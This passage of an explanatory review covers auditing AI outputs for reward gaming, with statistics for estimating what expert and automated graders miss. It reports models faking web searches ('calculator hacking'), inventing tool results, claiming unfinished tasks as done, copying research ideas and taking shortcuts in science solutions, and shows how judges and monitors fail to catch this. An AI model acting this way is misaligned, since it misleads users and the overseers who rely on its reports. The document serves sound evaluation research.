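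Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate for finding copied ideas, because many look for similar wording and a language model can describe an old method in new terms. For example, one paper might propose removing training texts that a small model predicts too easily. A proposal for "entropy-guided corpus distillation with a compact scorer" could describe the same procedure without sharing a sentence with the paper. In their case studies, Gupta and Pruthi found copied ideas that had passed several layers of filtering and expert review.

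Reviewers who are asked how novel an idea seems will mostly compare it with what they remember, while those asked to find its source will search for it. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. But Gupta and Pruthi did not randomly assign experts to the two instructions, and experts who expect copying may judge ordinary similarities more harshly. Since human researchers also build on earlier work, an auditor could mix in human-written proposals and see how many of those the same experts flag.

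Copying can also be a form of reward gaming. If an automated judge rewards proposals that seem novel but does not search the literature, a model can score well by reproducing little-known work. An expert who grades only the proposal's quality may also score it highly, as with the patches that coding agents copied from a project's history.

### Invented actions

A chatbot can claim a search it never made, just as a coding agent can report a speed test it never ran. OpenAI found an unusual case in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls this "calculator hacking".

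In an invented example, a user asks what a passport renewal costs for a family of four. The model remembers a fee from its training data and uses the browser tool only for the multiplication. It then gives a total and says it checked the current fees. An expert who looks up the fee and finds it correct will pass the answer, although the model never checked. If the fee has changed, the expert will find a wrong number but may blame an outdated website. In both cases, the answer could be identical to one based on a real search, but the log of tool calls would show only a multiplication.

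Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit would have revealed this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. They start with real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated audit then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader, which is a language model with written instructions, counts how often each kind occurs. For misleading behaviour, the grader is also given the new model's private reasoning.

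The researchers ran this test on GPT-5.1 after its release, when they already knew about calculator hacking. They describe the result as limited evidence that the audit is sensitive, because it is based on one fairly common behaviour. As far as they know, calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, the period they studied.

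They also measured how often later models invented actions in real conversations. The table shows cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing a result | 65 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 35 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16 | 8 |

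At a rate of 35 cases per 100,000 responses, a random sample of 400 has only about a 13% chance of containing any calculator hacking. These figures also depend on the automated grader, which the researchers say may be imperfect. One false alarm in every 5,000 responses would add 20 per 100,000 to each rate.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the real rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. The simulation can therefore show that a behaviour exists and still badly underestimate how common it will be.

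It is less clear what in training encouraged the behaviour. Williams and colleagues classify calculator hacking as reward hacking, but their paper does not describe the reward behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which appears to be the same behaviour. Training may have rewarded opening the browser without checking what the model did with it. A multiplication would then earn the same reward as a search and leave no web pages to cite. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, which fits a change in training, but successive releases differ in many ways. A better test would compare the rewards for responses with real searches and those with sham ones.

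Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but this may matter less than expected. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using a public collection of conversations, with and without the reasoning. Their estimates for misleading behaviour were off by an average factor of 2.5 with it and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They expect the reasoning to matter more for some behaviours than others. An expert also can't use a rough estimate of the overall rate to judge whether a particular answer describes a real search.

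An auditor can sometimes get around this by making the claimed action impossible. For GPT-5.2's system card, OpenAI asked the model questions that required web browsing while every call to the browsing tool returned an error. It also asked about scientific charts after removing the images. Any claim to have found something online or read a value off a chart must then be false, so a grader can recognise the fabrication from the final answer alone. Outsiders could do something similar by asking a chatbot to summarise a file they have not attached.

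GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to invent answers about the missing images. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts that required a strict format, such as a single whole number, so the model couldn't report the missing image without breaking the instructions. Such tests show what a model does when it can't carry out a step. They would not have caught calculator hacking, because the browser worked and the model used it for something else.

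## How can an audit estimate what its experts missed?

A count of the experts' flags leaves out gamed outputs that every expert passed and includes sound ones that an expert flagged by mistake. An auditor sometimes knows the right grade before any expert reads the output, as when the auditor asks a chatbot to summarise a file that isn't attached, but most audited outputs have no known grade. An auditor can estimate both kinds of error by planting outputs of known quality, comparing two reviewers' flags, fitting a statistical model to the grades, or waiting to see how the outputs turn out.

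### Planted control items

An auditor can use control items to measure how often experts miss gaming and how often they flag sound work. If the experts flag 30 of 50 items that contain planted gaming, their sensitivity is 60%. If they clear 95 of 100 items known to be sound, their specificity is 95%.

With these two figures, the auditor can correct the rate that the experts report. Their flags include gamed outputs they caught and sound outputs they flagged by mistake:

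observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed for medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the experts catch 60% of gamed outputs, wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and flag 6% of a random sample overall. The true rate of gaming is then (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or about 1.8%. In a sample of 1,000, about 18 outputs are gamed. The experts catch about 11 of those, miss 7, and flag 49 sound outputs, so about four out of five flags are false alarms.

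Because false alarms dominate when gaming is rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity:

| Specificity | True rate if experts flag 6% and sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|
| 93% | Below zero |
| 94% | 0% |
| 95% | 1.8% |
| 97% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 8.5% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. At a specificity of 95%, raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% lowers the corrected rate only from 1.8% to 1.3%. The correction can also produce a rate below zero, which is impossible. According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a negative result is a sign that the assumed sensitivity and specificity don't fit the data. It can also happen by chance in a small sample.

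Few audits can measure specificity precisely enough. Five false alarms on 100 sound items are compatible with a specificity from about 89% to 98%, so the true rate in the example could be anything from zero to about 7%. Even with 50 false alarms on 1,000 sound items, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 4%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated an automated judge's specificity from only three labelled examples for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

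*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles the uncertainty more carefully. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points raised by different reviewers were similar, and tested it on 164 pairs with known answers. It wrongly labeled 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) as similar, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. They estimated the error margin by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the sample of papers and varying GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity to reflect chance error in those measurements.

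An auditor who mainly wants the overall rate should plant mostly sound items. In the 6% example, the error margin is smallest with more than twenty sound items for each gamed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes an adaptive way to build the set of items with known answers to shrink the margin further. The auditor still needs gamed items to learn which kinds of gaming the experts overlook.

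Low sensitivity makes it hard to interpret an audit in which the experts flag nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that recognised about a fifth of the kinds of fault in an AI agent's work and reported no faults at all in one batch. The researchers conclude that, without independent human grades, a result of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate. If experts flag none of 400 random outputs, the rate of flags could still be as high as 0.75%. The true rate could then be as high as about 0.8% if the experts' sensitivity is 90%, or nearly 4% if it is 20%.

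METR's adjustment of its maintainers' verdicts was a simple case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. METR divided the acceptance rate by 68%, which is equivalent to using the formula with a sensitivity of 100%, meaning the maintainers never accepted a bad patch. If they had accepted 10% of the bad patches, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would have an adjusted score of 41% instead of 50%.

All of this assumes experts treat control items as they treat real outputs. If the planted gaming is cruder than real gaming, the measured sensitivity will be too high and the corrected rate too low. Suppose experts flag 10% of outputs, with a specificity of 99%. If they catch 90% of the planted gaming but only 30% of the real gaming, the corrected rate will be 10% when the true rate is 31%.

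An auditor can plant real gamed items, found through hidden tests or trajectories, rather than invented ones. However, these leave out any gaming that the tests and trajectories did not reveal.

Old control items may not suit a new model either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that anyone who reuses a grader's error rates across models must assume the rates stay the same. If training the model lowers reviewers' sensitivity, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, an auditor who relies on a sensitivity estimate from before the training will underestimate the number of faulty outputs.

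### Do experts miss more when faults are rare?

The number of control items also matters, because people who rarely find a target may become worse at finding it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did, according to the summary in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning* (Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown, 2013).

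Professionals show the same pattern. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with visible signs of cancer and 50 normal ones to the daily work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers in their work from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half were cancers.

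| | Daily work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those seven were not simply too faint to see. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have made the difference in misses smaller.

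*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average rise in misses when targets were rare. Searchers could still tell targets from other items about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. Small studies reported the largest effects, so the average may be exaggerated. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

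Auditors who see few gamed outputs could therefore miss a larger share of them. Particular kinds of gaming may be rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game that asked players to find 78 illegal items. Players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time with a 92% success rate, but the rate was only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

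These experiments used pictures, so they don't show how large the effect is for someone reading code or a legal memo. The effect could even reverse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after each image whether they had been right, feedback that experts in an audit seldom get. They also cite experiments in which people sorted items into categories without such feedback and, when one category became rare, began to include milder cases in it. An expert who has seen no gaming all day might similarly start to flag ordinary clumsiness, and the extra false alarms would distort the rate more than a few misses would.

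An auditor should not measure experts' error rates on a set that is half gamed and apply those error rates to work that is almost all sound. For example, if 1% of cases were cancers, the radiologists would flag about 20.5% of cases in daily work. If the auditor corrected that figure with their error rates from the laboratory, the estimated cancer rate would be −11%. Most of that error comes from the difference in false alarm rates between the laboratory and daily work, and that difference was not statistically significant.

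However, keeping control items rare requires a large sample. To hide 50 gamed items at a rate of 1%, an auditor needs about 5,000 outputs. In an audit of 400 outputs, the same 50 items would bring the share of gamed work above 10%, which might make the experts more alert than they would be in ordinary review.

Some organisations plant targets partly for that reason. Airport X-ray machines add images of guns or explosives to the scans of passengers' bags, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was not real. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with students who searched for rare letters. Planting extra targets among the real searches raised the share of real targets the students found without adding false alarms. When students searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one, the students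 did not get better at finding the other.

Planted items in an audit can therefore change the sensitivity they are supposed to measure. Experts who repeatedly see stored test answers may get better at noticing them, but not at noticing invented measurements. The measured sensitivity would then be too high for any kind of gaming the auditor did not plant. It is also unclear whether planted targets are the best way to make reviewers more careful, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

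### Two independent reviewers

When two experts grade the same outputs independently, the overlap between their flags gives an idea of what both missed. In the earlier table of 200 outputs, the first expert flagged 18, the second flagged 20, and both flagged 8. Assume for now that every flag was right. The first expert then caught 8 of the 20 faulty outputs that the second found, or 40%. If the first expert also caught 40% of all the faulty outputs, the 18 flags are 40% of the total, and the total is 45:

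estimated total = flags by the first × flags by the second / shared flags = 18 × 20 / 8 = 45

Together the experts found 30 different faulty outputs, so both missed an estimated 15.

Biologists developed capture–recapture to count wild animals by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspection, where several people read the same code or document and list its defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains how teams use it to decide whether to keep inspecting. If most defects appear on only one inspector's list, many probably remain, and if the lists largely overlap, few do. The 2014 paper also says that suitable estimates require at least four inspectors.

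With only two experts, a small change in the overlap between their flags changes the estimate a lot. If the experts had shared 6 flags instead of 8, the estimated number missed would be 28, and if they had shared 10, it would be 8. The auditor also has to record which outputs each expert flagged, because the overlap can't be calculated from the two totals alone.

False alarms usually make the estimate too high, because experts seldom raise the same one, and each flag raised by only one expert increases the estimated number of missed faults. Suppose that 6 of the 10 outputs flagged only by the first expert were sound, as were 6 of the 12 flagged only by the second. The estimate should then be 12 × 14 / 8 = 21 faulty outputs, of which the experts missed 3 rather than 15. A false alarm that both experts raise increases the overlap and can lower the estimate. An auditor can avoid both errors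 by having somebody investigate all 30 flagged outputs before calculating the estimate.

When experts tend to miss the same faults, the estimate of what they missed is too low, and investigating the flags doesn't correct it. In the earlier example of 40 faulty programs, two experts read the code without running it, and both found the same 20. The formula gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 20 = 20 faulty programs, which implies that the experts missed none, although they missed 20.

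People tend to miss the same things. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which participants searched the same displays twice. For some displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses were independent. The same person did both searches, but a fault that is hard for one expert to see is probably hard for another.

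*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses versions of the method that allow for some bugs being harder to find than others. These versions need more reviewers, and they can't estimate the number of faults that nobody had any chance of finding.

Choosing reviewers who work differently reduces shared blind spots but can make the estimate of missed faults too high. If one expert only reads programs and the other only runs them, they may flag few of the same faults, which inflates the formula's result. *Context Engineering* describes an extreme case in which the AI tool that wrote a document caught almost none of its false citations and arithmetic errors, and a second tool caught almost all of them. If the two tools had no finds in common, the formula would divide by zero, even though they missed hardly anything. Such a pair is still the better choice for finding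 as many faults as possible, but the auditor should estimate the misses in another way.

### Error rates without known answers

The two-reviewer formula works only because it assumes no false alarms. Without that assumption, the auditor has five unknowns: the true rate, and each expert's sensitivity and specificity. Two experts' verdicts give only three independent numbers (the shares of outputs flagged by both, by only the first, and by only the second).

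Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that a second set of outputs with a different rate of faults can solve this problem. The second set raises the number of observed values from three to six, but the number of unknowns only from five to six, because the only new unknown is the rate of faults in that set. The method assumes that each expert's error rates are the same in both sets, and that the experts' errors are independent of each other given an output's true grade. For an audit of reward gaming, the obvious two sets are the model's outputs before and after training. But if training makes faults harder to notice, as it did for Wen and colleagues' reviewers, the error rates differ between the sets and the method gives a wrong answer.

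With three or more experts, one set is enough. Three experts produce seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes it as inferring the true labels and the graders' reliability together. A computer usually does this in repeated steps:

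1. It makes a first guess at each output's true grade, for example by majority vote.
2. It compares each expert's grades with these guesses to estimate how often that expert misses faults and raises false alarms.
3. It estimates the true grades again, giving more weight to the experts who now seem reliable.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The method works well even when a grader is careless, because it soon gives that grader's verdicts little weight. Its basic form does not account for how hard each output is to grade. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD that assigns each item a difficulty but treats a grader's misses and false alarms as equally likely.

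Both methods can fail badly when experts miss the same faults. Suppose a third expert joins the two who read the 40 faulty programs, runs all 200 programs, and correctly flags all 40. The first two experts agree perfectly, and the third flags 20 programs that they did not. From these grades, the Dawid–Skene method would estimate that only 20 programs are faulty and that the third expert has a false-alarm rate of 11%. More grades of the same kind would make this wrong estimate look more certain.

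Having some known answers helps to prevent this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine labels from two language models, starting from 400 human labels. The researchers also built in the expectation that each model is right more often than wrong. Without that expectation, a reversed solution, in which every grader is usually wrong, can fit the data equally well. An audit's known answers would have to include faults that most experts miss, so the problem of finding good control items remains.

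### Later outcomes

Some faults become obvious later, as when a program fails, a journal retracts a paper or a court discovers that a cited case doesn't exist. The auditor can then look up how the experts graded the faulty output.

For decades, cancer screening programmes have estimated what they missed by reviewing the earlier mammograms of women diagnosed between two screenings. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, examined 158 such cancers. Screening had missed 26% of them through a technical error or a reader's mistake. Another 58% had shown no suspicious signs at the earlier screening, and 16% were invisible on a mammogram even at diagnosis. Counting all 158 as screening errors would have overstated the errors almost fourfold. An AI-written program may likewise fail because somebody later changed the system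 around it, so before counting the failure as an expert's miss, the auditor has to check whether the fault was present and visible when the expert graded the program.

Hindsight can bias the answer, as in the reviews of hospital deaths. Evans and colleagues cite estimates of missed cancers ranging from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis. An auditor should therefore mix the failed outputs with others that turned out well, and have new experts grade them all without knowing which ones failed.

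Later outcomes reveal only faults that cause noticeable harm. A patch copied from a project's history may work for years without anyone reporting it. Outputs from last month have also had less time to fail than those from last year, so a newer model can look better than it is.

An auditor who follows up only the flagged outputs will not find the cases the experts missed. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited*, describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors usually order the confirming test only after a positive result. A random recheck of cleared outputs has to be large to help. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a thorough recheck of 100 of the 940 cleared ones would have nearly an even chance of finding none of the 7 cases the experts missed.

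## What does an audit cost, and can automated judges make it cheaper?

Control items, second graders and rechecks of cleared outputs all take more expert time, which is the main expense of an audit:

cost = outputs × graders × hours per grade × hourly rate

If two experts both grade the same 200 outputs, spending an hour on each, the grading takes 400 hours and costs $40,000 at $100 an hour. If 1% of outputs are gamed and the pair catches 60% of those, the sample will contain two gamed outputs on average and the experts will find an average of 1.2, at a cost of about $33,000 per gamed output found.

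The size of the sample makes no difference to that last figure, because it cancels out:

cost per case found = graders × hours × rate / (prevalence × sensitivity)

The cost of finding a gamed output depends most on prevalence. In the earlier monitor example, 60% of the flagged outputs were gamed, so the same two experts would find cases among them for about $560 each. But an auditor who reads only flagged outputs can't estimate the overall rate. To measure a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, the auditor needs about 1,500 random outputs, which would cost $300,000 to grade with two experts or $150,000 with one.

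### Pay and review times

Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI developers, publishes its average pay. Fortune (2026) reported an average of $86 an hour in January. A later Swedish news report, Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, puts it at $111, with advertised rates of $110 to $250 for doctors, $60 to $150 for lawyers and $60 to $180 for finance experts. *AI Training Coding Jobs*, from AITraining.jobs, a job board that earns commission on some of its links, gives a median of $60 an hour for programmers. All of these are advertised or company figures for AI training work in general, not for audits.

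Review times are harder to find. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took, but its report does not give the results. The contractors who looked for planted bugs in ChatGPT's code took a median of about 50 minutes. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the task, so grading took about a quarter as long.

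The table applies these figures to an audit of 200 outputs with two graders. The last column assumes, as before, that 1% of outputs are gamed and that the pair catches 60% of them. The figure of one hour for medical and legal answers is also an assumption.

| Work | Time per grade | Hourly pay | Cost of grading | Cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 50 minutes | $60 | $20,000 | $17,000 |
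| Professional documents | 109 minutes | $111 | $81,000 | $67,000 |
| Medical answers | 60 minutes | $110–$250 | $44,000–$100,000 | $37,000–$83,000 |
| Legal answers | 60 minutes | $60–$150 | $24,000–$60,000 | $20,000–$50,000 |

Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of one review at only $86, which would make the total in the second row about $34,000. They used the median wage for each occupation, which they say probably understates the cost of such experienced people.

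The client also pays the recruiter. According to Dagens PS, Mercor pays its experts more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. If the two figures cover the same work, clients pay roughly $1.35 for every dollar an expert receives. The auditor must also pay for writing definitions, resolving disputes and preparing control items. For one set of finance questions described below, each question and its reference answer took about an hour to write and check, so 100 such control items would add about 100 hours of work before grading.

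Companies audit a sample instead of everything because of these costs. In *GDPval*, GPT-5 did the tasks for less than 1/400 of what the professionals cost. But when an expert reviewed every output and redid any that were worse than a human's, the process was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do all the tasks.

### Cheaper hours

Giving graders less time makes an audit cheaper, but they will probably miss more cases of reward gaming. If halving the time also halves the share of cases they catch, the audit finds half as many cases at the same cost per case. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert on a leading AI lab's project whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. A grader under those terms has a reason to skip the slow checks, such as opening a cited source, that expose many fabrications.

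Hourly pay does not reward careful work. METR added a bonus to its maintainers' hourly pay if their peers rated the reviews as high quality. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI's work. An auditor who doesn't check for this may pay expert rates for a language model's verdicts.

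### GDPval's automated grader

An auditor can also use a language model openly. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 that compares two pieces of work, as their experts did. Its judgments matched the experts' 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The two rates are close, but both are modest, since chance alone could produce about 50%.

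The automated grader agreed less with experts when it graded work by OpenAI's more capable models. For other companies' models, its agreement with experts was closer to the experts' agreement with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own responses. Agreement figures alone don't show whether the grader scored work too high or too low, but if it favoured OpenAI's models, comparing them with other companies' models would be unfair even though the average agreement looked acceptable.

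The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader could not handle them, for reasons such as having no internet access, being able to run only one programming language, or having trouble with sounds other than speech. They recommend human experts as the main method and do not consider the grader a full substitute.

For an audit of reward gaming, the judge must also be different from the proxy reward. In another *GDPval* experiment, a GPT-5 judge picked the best of four attempts at each task. If an auditor used the same judge to grade the winners, any features that misled the judge the first time would probably mislead it again.

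### Right answers reached by shortcuts

A larger test of automated judges concerns a kind of fault that is visible only in the working. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Benchmarks usually score only the final answer, so a model can get full credit by guessing an answer and checking that it fits. The researchers call this "solution hacking" and use three tests to identify it:

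- Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test? A guess at a minor intermediate value does not count.
- Does the method avoid the skill in question? An unusual method that still uses the skill is legitimate.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that a guess is compatible with some of the conditions?

The same technique, such as trying out a candidate answer, can therefore be sound in one solution and a shortcut in another. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt. It proposed thallium sulfate from memory, confirmed that 81% of its mass is metal, as the problem required, and stopped without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). In a similar problem, a model also tried out a candidate, but its solution was clean because it first derived an equation from the data, then checked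 every condition and used the equation to rule out the alternatives.

To measure how well a language model could apply these tests, the researchers had experts grade 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The problems came from science olympiads, other hard sources and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The experts had PhDs in the relevant subject and did not know which solutions an earlier automated judge had flagged. One expert graded each solution and later rechecked the grades for mistakes. They found shortcuts in 35.2% of the solutions.

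The final automated judge was a majority vote of the same three models. No model voted on its own solutions, and in those cases the other two both had to flag a solution for the flag to count. Letting models vote on their own work would have raised agreement with the experts from 75.4% to 77.7%, but the researchers gave that up to make comparisons between models fairer. The published counts cover 293 of the 300 solutions:

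| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert found a shortcut | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| Expert found none | 32 | 158 | 190 |

The judge missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts found and flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, but a judge that cleared everything would have agreed on 65%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.45. The researchers used 180 of the solutions to improve the judge's instructions, but agreement was almost the same on the 120 they had kept back.

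The judge did worst in chemistry, where it caught 44% of the shortcuts, compared with 58% in physics and 76% in mathematics. Ren and colleagues examined cases where an earlier version of the judge disagreed with the experts. They concluded that the judge assessed whether a text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had carried out the important steps. In one solution, the model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23 × 23 × 1,867.

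Adding more judges might not help. In a separate comparison, Claude and Gemini agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.81, much higher than either model's agreement with the experts. Judges also differ in strictness. On the same 300 solutions, Claude flagged 26% and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%, so the choice of judge could nearly double the rate an auditor reports.

### What the judge found

Ren and colleagues then used the judge on 3,528 solutions by 11 models. It flagged 12.3% of solutions by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3, the lowest share, and 60.4% of those by OpenAI's much older GPT-4.1, the highest. Among answers that a benchmark would have marked correct, GPT-4.1 again had the highest flagged share (44.1%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (8.2%).

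This is a gap between a proxy (the final answer) and an estimate of what experts would accept. It doesn't show that training caused the gap. Ren and colleagues conjecture that training may have caused it, because a reward for correct final answers is the same for a lucky guess as for a derivation. The flagged share fell across successive GPT and Gemini versions. It also fell from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, then rose from 20% to 35% with Opus 4.8. These versions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the reward.

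The researchers also told three models not to use shortcuts and let them say they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so much of the lost accuracy had come from solutions the judge considered shortcuts. An auditor could repeat this test cheaply, but the models may also have learned from the instructions how to make shortcuts look more like derivations, and the judge already misses many such shortcuts.

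### Are the reported rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues describe all of their reported rates as lower bounds, because the judge missed more shortcuts (40) than it raised false alarms (32). But when shortcuts are rare, false alarms can outnumber misses. With the judge's measured error rates, the flagged share would be:

| True share with shortcuts | Share the judge would flag |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
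| 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 39% |

The judge underestimates the rate only if its misses outnumber its false alarms, that is, if 0.39 × true rate is greater than 0.17 × (1 − true rate). This holds when the true rate is above about 30%. Below that, it overestimates the rate.

The judge flagged less than 30% of the work of seven of the 11 models, so the claim is doubtful for them. A judge that flags 17% of clean solutions should flag about 17% of a model's work even if the model never takes a shortcut, but it flagged only 12.3% of Kimi-K3's. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true rate of about −10% for Kimi-K3, which is impossible, and 98% for GPT-4.1. So either the judge's error rates differ between models or the measured rates are wrong.

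The judge's error rates clearly differ by problem difficulty. It flagged 2.2% of 603 solutions to easy textbook problems, so its false-alarm rate there can't be much above 2%. If that rate were also 2% on Kimi-K3's solutions, and the judge still missed 39% of shortcuts, the reported rate would understate any true rate above 5%, and the 12.3% would be a lower bound. No expert graded any of Kimi-K3's solutions, so we don't know whether those error rates apply to them.

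The threshold also depends on how the researchers chose the 300 solutions. They included extra solutions that the first automated judge had flagged, so that experts would see enough shortcuts. Flagged solutions made up 36% of the sample, but only about 13% to 31% of the same models' work, depending on the subject. The sample therefore contains too many clean solutions that look suspicious, which exaggerates the false-alarm rate, and too few shortcuts that look innocent, which understates the miss rate. Correcting for both would bring the threshold below 30%.

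For the first judge, Ren and colleagues did make such a correction, by weighting the flagged and cleared groups by their real shares. The estimates for the three models rose from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. Using the average error rates published for each subject gives lower corrected estimates of about 33% for both mathematics and chemistry, perhaps because the researchers corrected each model separately, but these are still increases. The claim of a lower bound is therefore probably right on average for the three models whose work the experts graded, but much less certain for the other eight.

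The experts' own grades are also uncertain, because only one expert graded each solution and nobody knows how often two would have agreed. If a second expert would also have matched the first about 75% of the time, the judge would be about as reliable as another expert, and some of its "misses" would be the first expert's mistakes. At 95% agreement, the judge would be a poor substitute. Each expert rechecked their own grades, but this doesn't show how often two experts would agree, because an expert may repeat the same misunderstanding. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some cases were borderline and that about 3% of the problems were faulty.

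### Judges that can't solve the task

A judge may miss errors because it could not have answered the question. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 questions written by business and finance professionals and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning. One question is how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts after nine months. Answering it requires knowing the accounting rule and doing the arithmetic.

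Six language models answered the questions. People who had the correct answers in front of them, mostly the same finance professionals, then marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models also served as judges. A judge received no reference answer, its own answer to the question, or one written by a person. The table shows the kappa between GPT-4o and the human graders when it judged one response at a time:

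| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o's verdicts were only slightly better than chance on questions it could not answer itself, unless it was given a correct reference answer. The other four judges showed the same general pattern. Judges were also more likely to accept a wrong response if they had written it, especially when they had no reference answer or used their own as the reference.

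Krumdick and colleagues left out the 14% of responses on which the graders could not agree, which probably raised all the kappas. The judge models are also old. A current model could answer many of these questions and would probably grade the responses well, but auditors now need to check models that attempt much harder problems.

This weakness is especially serious for detecting reward gaming. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models took shortcuts more often when they failed to solve a problem properly. A judge about as capable as the model will often be unable to solve the same problems, so it will be least reliable where the model is most likely to take shortcuts. Ren and colleagues also partly attribute the judge's poor results in chemistry to its limited ability.

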